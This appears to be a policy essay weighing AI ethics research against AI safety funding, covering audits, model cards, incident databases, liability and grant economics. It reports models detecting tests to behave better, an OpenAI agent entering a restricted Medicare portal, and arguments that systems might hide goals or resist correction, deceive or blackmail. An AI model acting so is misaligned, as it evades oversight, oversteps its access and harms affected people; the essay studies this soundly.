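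Suppose a model would do something disastrous in one task out of a million. An auditor who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the failure. If n independent tests produce no failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05 when n is large. To be that confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor therefore needs about three million tests without a failure.

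The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, so even three million tests would prove little if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. Buolamwini and Gebru did not have this problem, because facial-analysis software does not detect that an auditor has chosen the photographs. Apollo Research lists models' detection of tests among the main limits of outside testing.

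In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), formerly of Open Philanthropy, doubts that auditors have much of a standard to apply yet. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. Auditors of hiring software also disagree about how to define fairness, but they can calculate it once they choose a definition.

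Safety auditors can look for warning signs before a disaster. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for undermining their controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Staff can observe some of these things directly, and a failure is useful evidence even if a clean result is not. But the method is more like an accident investigation than a survey of error rates.

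Some expertise in present harms also applies to catastrophic risk. Irene Solaiman, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness evaluators and now Hugging Face's policy chief, argued in October that auditors must look beyond the model because the software around it can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The study of delusional conversations with chatbots supported the same conclusion.

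### Model cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced model cards in a 2019 paper at the conference now called FAccT. A model card describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it, how well it works for different groups of people and when not to use it. The year before, Gebru and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft Research, had proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records who collected the data, from whom, why and with what permission. Technology companies funded much of the work on both by paying the researchers' salaries.

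AI companies now publish "system cards" with major new models. These are direct successors to model cards, and they report tests for dangerous abilities alongside ordinary performance. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and acting alone for long periods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards where possible and relevant, and named METR and Apollo among the testers.

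The practice of publishing a model's weaknesses carried over to catastrophic risk but lost part of its original purpose. A model card was meant to break results down by group, so that a buyer could see whom the errors might harm. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has no similar breakdown. The company also writes the card itself, so readers learn about failures only if it looked for them and chose to report them.

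Datasheets have fared worse. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero for explaining how it acquired the training data for two of its models. OpenAI said in its system card only that the data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers.

Better records of training data would help both ethics and safety researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly study where data came from so that they can hold someone accountable, while safety researchers use the same information to understand what a model can do or has memorised. An artist could use such a record to learn that a company had copied her work, and a safety tester could use it to learn that the test questions were in the model's training data.

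Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compare datasheets and model cards with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and the resemblance here is looser. A model card can list good and bad results without drawing a conclusion, but whoever writes a safety case has to defend one, and a reviewer can attack any step. OpenAI has begun writing safety cases for training its models, and Transluce will be able to read some of the documents behind them.

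### Incident databases and the Medicare breach

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Sean McGregor led the project at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded and helped to fund. He modelled the database on aviation's records of accidents and near misses. Volunteers and editors collect news reports, group those about the same event, and make them searchable, so a company planning to use face recognition in its shops can look up what has gone wrong for others.

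The database can use the same format for harms of any size or type. A report of a false arrest, a driverless-car crash or an agent breaking into a government computer needs a date, a system, a developer, a victim and an account of what happened. But the database can include only events that somebody has made public, and that can take a long time, as the Australian government discovered in 2026.

On 18 June an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

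Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach about two weeks after the agency learned of it. He said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell anyone, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays within his own government too.

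A law aimed at catastrophic risk might not have helped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had nothing to report. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach promptly, the report would have gone to California rather than to the Australian government.

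Present-harms researchers have long worked with smaller events, and their approach fits this case better. Reports of a few false matches can reveal a faulty face-recognition system before it leads to many arrests. Similarly, an agent that opens files in a statistics portal gives officials a warning, with little harm done, about what a more capable agent might do elsewhere. A rule that required reports of even minor incidents would cover both cases.

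Whatever the harm, researchers can't calculate how often AI systems fail from incident records alone, because they also need to know how often people used the systems safely. If a database lists 100 incidents this year and 50 last year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. Researchers can still learn from the records how a failure happened, which is what an investigator of a near miss most needs to know.

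### Liability and consumer law

Liability law is much older than AI, and victims' lawyers, courts and public agencies have paid to develop it. It makes those who cause harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to be careful. That incentive weakens as the possible damage grows beyond what they can pay. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. A company that could pay only a tenth of that has too little reason to prevent the rest of the damage.

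In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in which courts could award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have been catastrophic. Suppose a practice has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a minor accident through the same fault. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. If the company will pay only after minor accidents, it must pay an extra $10 billion for each one to cover that loss.

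The idea is attractive in a case like the Medicare breach because ordinary damages would be small if nobody lost private data or money. But it would be hard to use. A judge who wanted to award more would have to estimate how likely a similar failure was to end in disaster, and Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods applies in court as well.

Consumer law lets a court or agency act sooner. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The commission relied on its general power over unfair business practices, so it did not need a law about AI.

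The consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying something similar on a much larger scale. On 12 November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

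California's unfair competition law is partly suited to this purpose because it lets a judge order a business to stop a practice. But private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend its own resources countering the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that building a model is unfair before the model has caused the disaster they fear, whereas the Federal Trade Commission could point to customers whom Rite Aid had already wronged.

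The suit could also discourage executives from giving warnings, since lawyers may advise them to give fewer if those warnings become evidence against their companies. A law requiring companies to disclose specific risks would reduce that problem because it would penalize silence too.

### Whistleblower law

Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of race and sex discrimination, helped pass California's Silenced No More Act in 2021, which lets workers speak about harassment and discrimination even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. The act does not protect workers who warn that a model is dangerous. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and other companies complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

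California's 2025 law filled part of this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on the older laws.

Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to raise concerns, but OpenAI's terms limit this. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. That may protect trade secrets, but it would also deter anyone who wanted to report a manager in confidence. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so California's protections would probably not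 cover one who warned the public in breach of the agreement.

Whistleblower law applies to both present harms and catastrophic risk, mainly because a company can fire, sue or isolate a worker who reveals a biased product as easily as one who reveals a dangerous product. Legislators could protect both kinds of worker in a single statute, but California has so far used separate ones.

### What existential-risk funders have paid for

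Existential-risk funders have funded audits and legal work, mostly on advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research about $1.5 million in 2023 to test models for deception. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to METR was just over a third of that. The fund's grants to JUSTICE and Foxglove, and the Future of Life Institute's award to Peter Asaro for research on liability, were even smaller.

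Existential-risk funders have a less direct connection to incident databases. Researchers at the Georgetown centre founded with Open Philanthropy money developed a scheme for classifying entries in the AI Incident Database. The nonprofit that now runs the database had early support from the Waking Up Foundation, set up by the writer Sam Harris. Harris is sympathetic to effective altruism, but the foundation is not mainly an existential-risk funder. No large existential-risk funder appears to have paid for the original work on model cards or datasheets.

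The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support Encode, which co-sponsored California's 2025 law. Through Encode, these funders helped create the law's incident-reporting duty and whistleblower protection. But legislators wrote both provisions around catastrophic risk, so a welfare agency whose software wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud would not have to report it under the law.

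## Would paying for AI ethics research have lowered catastrophic risk?

If existential-risk funders had moved a tenth of their AI grants to present-harms research starting in 2016, and spread the money evenly across the field, catastrophic risk would probably be no lower today. Much of that research has little bearing on catastrophe, and AI safety was very short of money at the time. Smaller sums for well-chosen subjects, such as surveillance or AI-generated disinformation, might have lowered the risk. Both are guesses, because nobody has measured how much present-harms research reduces catastrophic risk. But a simple model shows how large the effect would have to be for such funding to have lowered the risk overall.

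### What the money would have replaced

This counterfactual changes how the funders divided their giving but not the total. Open Philanthropy had given roughly $400 million to AI by 2024, so a tenth of that would have been about $40 million. That is more than the $27 million fund that donors set up in 2017 for AI ethics and governance.

Paying for AI ethics research would have lowered catastrophic risk overall only if it reduced that risk by more than the grants it replaced. Some of what Coefficient Giving considers its successes in AI safety might have been lost. Redwood Research developed ways to keep safeguards working even when a model tries to subvert them, and Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar work. The training programme MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact's online courses have trained more than 4,500 people.

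But these are a funder's favourite grants, and a funder with less to spend would presumably have cut its weakest ones. If Open Philanthropy had paid for ethics research by cutting its $30 million grant to OpenAI, anyone who thinks OpenAI made the race to build powerful AI more dangerous would count that as an improvement, even if the research had achieved nothing.

### When a dollar does as much in either field

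Under the logarithmic formula, the next dollar in a field is worth k divided by the field's yearly spending. Call that spending S for AI safety and E for present-harms research, and assume for now that k is the same for both. All the good that safety work does counts towards lowering catastrophic risk. Only a share t of the good that present-harms research does counts towards it, and this share is the transfer fraction. The next dollar therefore lowers catastrophic risk by k/S in safety and by tk/E in present harms. The two are equal when

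t = E/S

Suppose, for illustration, that present-harms work receives $100 million a year and safety work receives $300 million. The break-even transfer fraction is then one third. A donor who cares only about catastrophe should move some money to present harms if the actual fraction is higher, and leave the money where it is if the fraction is lower.

Moving a large sum requires a higher transfer fraction, because each dollar moved makes safety money scarcer and ethics money less scarce. Moving a tenth of the safety budget, or $30 million, gains tk ln(130/100), or 0.262tk, and loses k ln(300/270), or 0.105k, so the transfer fraction has to be at least 40 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, the best amount to move would be about $33 million, which would leave present harms with half as much money as safety.

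A subfield that gets $20 million a year would need a transfer fraction of only 20/300, or about 7 per cent, if doubling its budget did as much good overall as doubling the budget for all of AI safety. The table relaxes that assumption, again with invented numbers.

| Example | Yearly spending | Good from doubling it (safety = 1) | Transfer fraction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All present-harms research | $100 million | 1 | 33% |
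| An average fifth of the field | $20 million | 0.2 | 33% |
| A fifth that supplies half the field's good | $20 million | 0.5 | 13% |
| A fifth that supplies all the field's good | $20 million | 1 | 7% |

As with neglectedness, a subfield is a better buy than its field only if it produces a larger share of the field's benefits than it receives of the field's funding. The transfer fraction will also vary between subfields. Research on how governments use AI to watch their critics plausibly matters to someone worried about permanent dictatorship, while a study of errors in a photo-sorting app probably doesn't. So a donor's estimate of how much "AI ethics" as a whole lowers catastrophic risk will be an average that describes few of its projects.

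The required fraction has also changed over time. The 2026 figures are about $120 million for the main public-interest programmes and $1.5 billion for existential-risk funders, which makes the fraction 8 per cent. If the true figure for present harms is nearer $500 million, the fraction is 33 per cent. Safety spending was far smaller in 2016, and if the two fields had received equal sums that year, the required fraction would have been 100 per cent. By this reasoning, the case for moving money was much weaker in 2016 than it is now.

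But foundations can save money, which complicates the comparison. A dollar that Good Ventures spent on fairness in 2018 might have come out of its AI safety spending in 2026, when an extra dollar did much less. The foundation would also have lost whatever that dollar earned in the meantime. Holden Karnofsky found in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, so a new ethics programme might have hurt AI safety more by taking up grantmakers' attention than by using grant money.

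### Where the model breaks down

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains logarithmic returns by treating a field as a collection of separate problems, some of which take thousands of times as much work as others, and assuming that the harder ones are not reliably more valuable. If there are as many problems costing about $10 million as about $1 million, solving the expensive group costs ten times as much for a similar benefit. Each doubling of the field's total spending therefore adds roughly the same amount of good.

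Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field and does not suit a field in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Both warnings apply here, because AI safety and fairness research were young in 2016 and a reliable solution to alignment might be worth more than everything else in AI safety combined.

Returns may also diminish more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total resources double from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. If returns always fell that slowly, the required transfer fraction in the first example would be about 59 per cent instead of 33, because safety's larger budget would reduce the value of further safety funding by less.

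A more serious difficulty is that the model treats the two fields as working on separate problems. When they work on the same one, a dollar for ethics research is worth t dollars for safety research, so the safety dollar is the better choice whenever t is below 1, however little funding ethics gets. Take transparency, meaning people's ability to see how a system reaches its decisions. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, calls it the most obvious case of work that helps with both current systems and alignment, and counts it as a core part of six of 11 proposals for aligning very capable AI. But safety funders already pay for transparency research. To lower risk more than a safety grant would, a grant for present-harms research usually has to fund something that safety grants don't.

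The model can also underestimate the value of ethics research. One reader of the post pointed out that neglecting part of a field is fine if another part can substitute for it, but not if each is useless without the other. A method for controlling dangerous models may achieve little until a regulator can make companies use it. In that case, creating the first competent regulator is worth more than improving the method further.

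The same post contains perhaps the closest thing to a published estimate of the transfer fraction. It assumes that academic work in areas next to AI safety is 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at aligning very capable AI, which would make the fraction 0.2. It still concludes that these academics' total contribution is at least on the same order as that of the dedicated safety researchers, because there are so many of them. It estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI.

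Readers disagreed with the discount. One thought that dedicated researchers did about 70 per cent of the valuable work, which implies a much larger discount for academics' work. Another could not say whether ignorance of catastrophic risk would make someone's research 10 or 98 per cent less useful. The estimate also covers only technical AI research, not law or sociology, and doesn't allow for how crowded each field is. Taken at face value, 0.2 (20 per cent) would fall short of the 33 per cent in the first example but exceed the 8 per cent suggested by the lower 2026 figure.

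### A wider political coalition

Technical safety grants do not buy allies. Between 2018 and 2021 several researchers argued that the two communities should work together, though they wrote more about research and policy than about grants. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they unite around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about the long term should care about present issues because today's policies and collaborations could shape later outcomes, and that people focused on the present could use the other side's forecasting.

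In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) made the fullest case for a coalition. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people back the same rule for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. A civil-rights lawyer might support a bill restricting AI surveillance because police use it against protesters, while a longtermist might support the same bill out of fear that a future government could use surveillance to keep its own values in force forever. Stix and Maas thought such agreements could also cover military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that others might misuse.

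Stix and Maas supported their argument for unity with two historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences agreed on concrete goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, fell into a public quarrel in 2003 that left outsiders with a caricature of their field. These examples make the argument plausible but can't show how often unity works, since Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate it.

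Their warning about public quarrels looks prescient after the dispute over the 2023 pause letter. They feared that officials would start to treat a divided community as a set of interest groups, and that chances to shape policy would disappear as the field's habits became fixed. If they were right, joint work was most worth funding in the early years, which is when the case for it is weakest under the logarithmic model.

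Other events are harder to fit to the theory. President Biden's executive order covered both discrimination and catastrophic risk only months after the quarrel, so the lack of a united front did not keep either subject out. Public Citizen has now sued AI companies partly because of the danger to humanity. That suggests such groups can become allies, but not that earlier grants would have brought them in sooner. The best evidence that the funders could have helped build a coalition is the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant for Heather Roff's work on autonomous weapons with the disarmament group Article 36. Stix and Maas name military AI as an area where the two sides had already collaborated.

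One objection is that other donors would have paid for the ethics research anyway. If Ford and similar foundations had withdrawn 50 cents from present-harms research for every dollar that existential-risk funders put in, the field would have grown by only half as much, and the required transfer fraction in the first example would double to two thirds. The objection probably holds for famous organisations, which can find other donors, but it is weaker for groups like those the European AI & Society Fund turned away in 2025 for lack of money.

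Funding an ally can also make its support less persuasive. Coefficient Giving says a group's donors matter more in policy work than in, say, delivering services, because they affect how others see the group. Many of its grantees want to get less than half their income from any one source. A civil-rights group that endorsed AI safety soon after receiving a large grant from Good Ventures would persuade few people who weren't already convinced. Small grants for joint projects would have been safer than paying for an ally's whole budget.

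### Earlier regulators and auditors

Officials who had spent several years investigating hiring and welfare software might have been better prepared for more capable AI, because they would have known how to demand records from a company and which excuses to distrust. Stix and Maas argue that rules written for current systems are often the second-best tool for a new problem, but better than waiting for ideal rules. They also note that scandals over discrimination and surveillance had already driven policy, as when Britain faced protests over a biased system for sorting visa applications.

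Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme they are. People who treat these as one question can miss the lasting effects of current systems. An unfair algorithm might entrench inequality for generations, and products that collect a lot of data might permanently change what people expect to keep private. A donor interested in the long run could have used these distinctions to look for such cases without funding every study of present AI.

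The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues that work on present harms tends to react to scandals, though mistakes become harder to repair as the stakes rise. It also argues that work on human-level AI rests on assumptions too broad to give officials much guidance. The essay recommends looking five to 15 years ahead, when effects are near enough to predict but far enough off to change. A researcher who followed this advice in 2016 would have studied the AI of 2021 to 2031.

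Present-harms research may also have pushed companies towards alignment work without a regulator requiring it. One reader of the post on academic research, who was deploying AI in hospital radiology clinics, thought that commercial pressure to make models reliable was already enormous. The reader also expected Google and Microsoft to work hard to align their language models after embarrassments such as Google's photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. If that is right, auditors who exposed such failures helped AI safety. But companies may mostly fix whatever embarrasses them and leave faults that outsiders can't see.

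The main objection is that the money would have been taken from core technical work, including the specialist testing that regulators now need. Apollo Research's tests for deception, which Open Philanthropy helped pay for, require skills that nobody would have learned by auditing hiring software. Governments can also undo early gains, as Britain did when it told its AI institute not to focus on bias.

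Coefficient Giving says it was slow to act on its view that more capable AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and that it is now catching up. So it believes it should have spent more on technical research, which is the opposite of what the bridging argument recommends. The funder's view of its own spending is not independent evidence, but it does show that ethics research was not the only candidate for additional funding.

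### Whose values count

Someone has to decide what an aligned system should aim at. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the ratings of 100 people, and on some question 60 want one kind of answer and 40 want the opposite. A system that follows the majority will disappoint the same 40 people every time the question comes up. Ethics researchers ask who the raters are, who chose them and what the minority is owed. These questions matter to longtermists too, because if a very powerful system later acted on one group's answers everywhere, a mistake could be impossible to reverse.

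Existential-risk funders have already paid for some AI ethics research, including Vincent Conitzer's work on moral decisions in 2015 and a laboratory in Australia that studies the political philosophy of AI. More money would have enlarged a small programme. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for part of this research. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust. It might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a sofa cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its makers have to find better ways of telling it what people want. They have less reason to care whether people who never buy the product had a say.

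Safety researchers can answer that a perfect statement of human values is no use if an AI system only pretends to follow it. Häggström explains why some of them expect this problem to appear only in highly capable systems. On this account, almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so greater intelligence alone would not make a system kind. But systems with very different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help with nearly any goal. A system that understood this might hide its goals until it was strong enough to resist correction. A weaker system could not resist successfully and might never try, so even a thorough audit of it could miss the danger.

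This is a good argument against relying on ethics research, but not against funding any. Even if safety researchers learn to control very capable systems, whoever controls those systems will still need to decide whose values count, and a good answer takes years to work out. The argument also depends on the danger staying hidden for a long time. Current models have already tried to deceive or blackmail people in tests, so researchers can study early versions of the problem. But safety researchers have done most of that work so far, and it is not obvious that fairness researchers would have done it sooner.

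### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe, whereas the arguments so far treat research on them as preparation for a later danger. In the usual "decisive" story, a superintelligent system escapes control and destroys or permanently cripples humanity in one abrupt event. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" story, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

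Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, and hackers get into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators. Governments watch nearly everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer trust any source of news, so they cannot agree on what has happened, and governments busy with riots at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

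Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shock of this size has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from it. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 100,000. If years of smaller harms raise the chance of never recovering to 1 in 100, the yearly risk becomes 1 in 10,000, which is ten times higher even though the shock is no more likely. Research that kept institutions trustworthy would then lower catastrophic risk even if it didn't address superintelligence.

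One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that the problem is complex but argues that ignoring the complexity would be worse. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share warnings, alongside central control of the most advanced AI.

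Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think an accumulative catastrophe less plausible than a decisive one, and wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms compound. The call for equal attention needs more support than the claim about plausibility, because the paper gives no probabilities and research on an equally plausible scenario can still be a worse use of the next dollar. Existential-risk funders also already fund work on two of the dangers in the paper's scenario, AI-assisted hacking and engineered pathogens.

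A donor who accepted the whole argument could still have funded some kinds of present-harms research more than others. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and built the scenario from those that could damage whole systems. Surveillance, disinformation and mass unemployment cause most of the damage in it, and discrimination plays a smaller part.

Kasirzadeh recommends computer simulations of how the harms interact, which could make the transfer fraction less of a guess. A researcher could model a country's power grid, banks and news media, remove one harm at a time, and record how often the country recovers from the same blackout. The results would depend heavily on the assumptions. But if halving disinformation prevented many more collapses than halving biased lending across a range of assumptions, a donor would have some reason to fund work on disinformation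 first.
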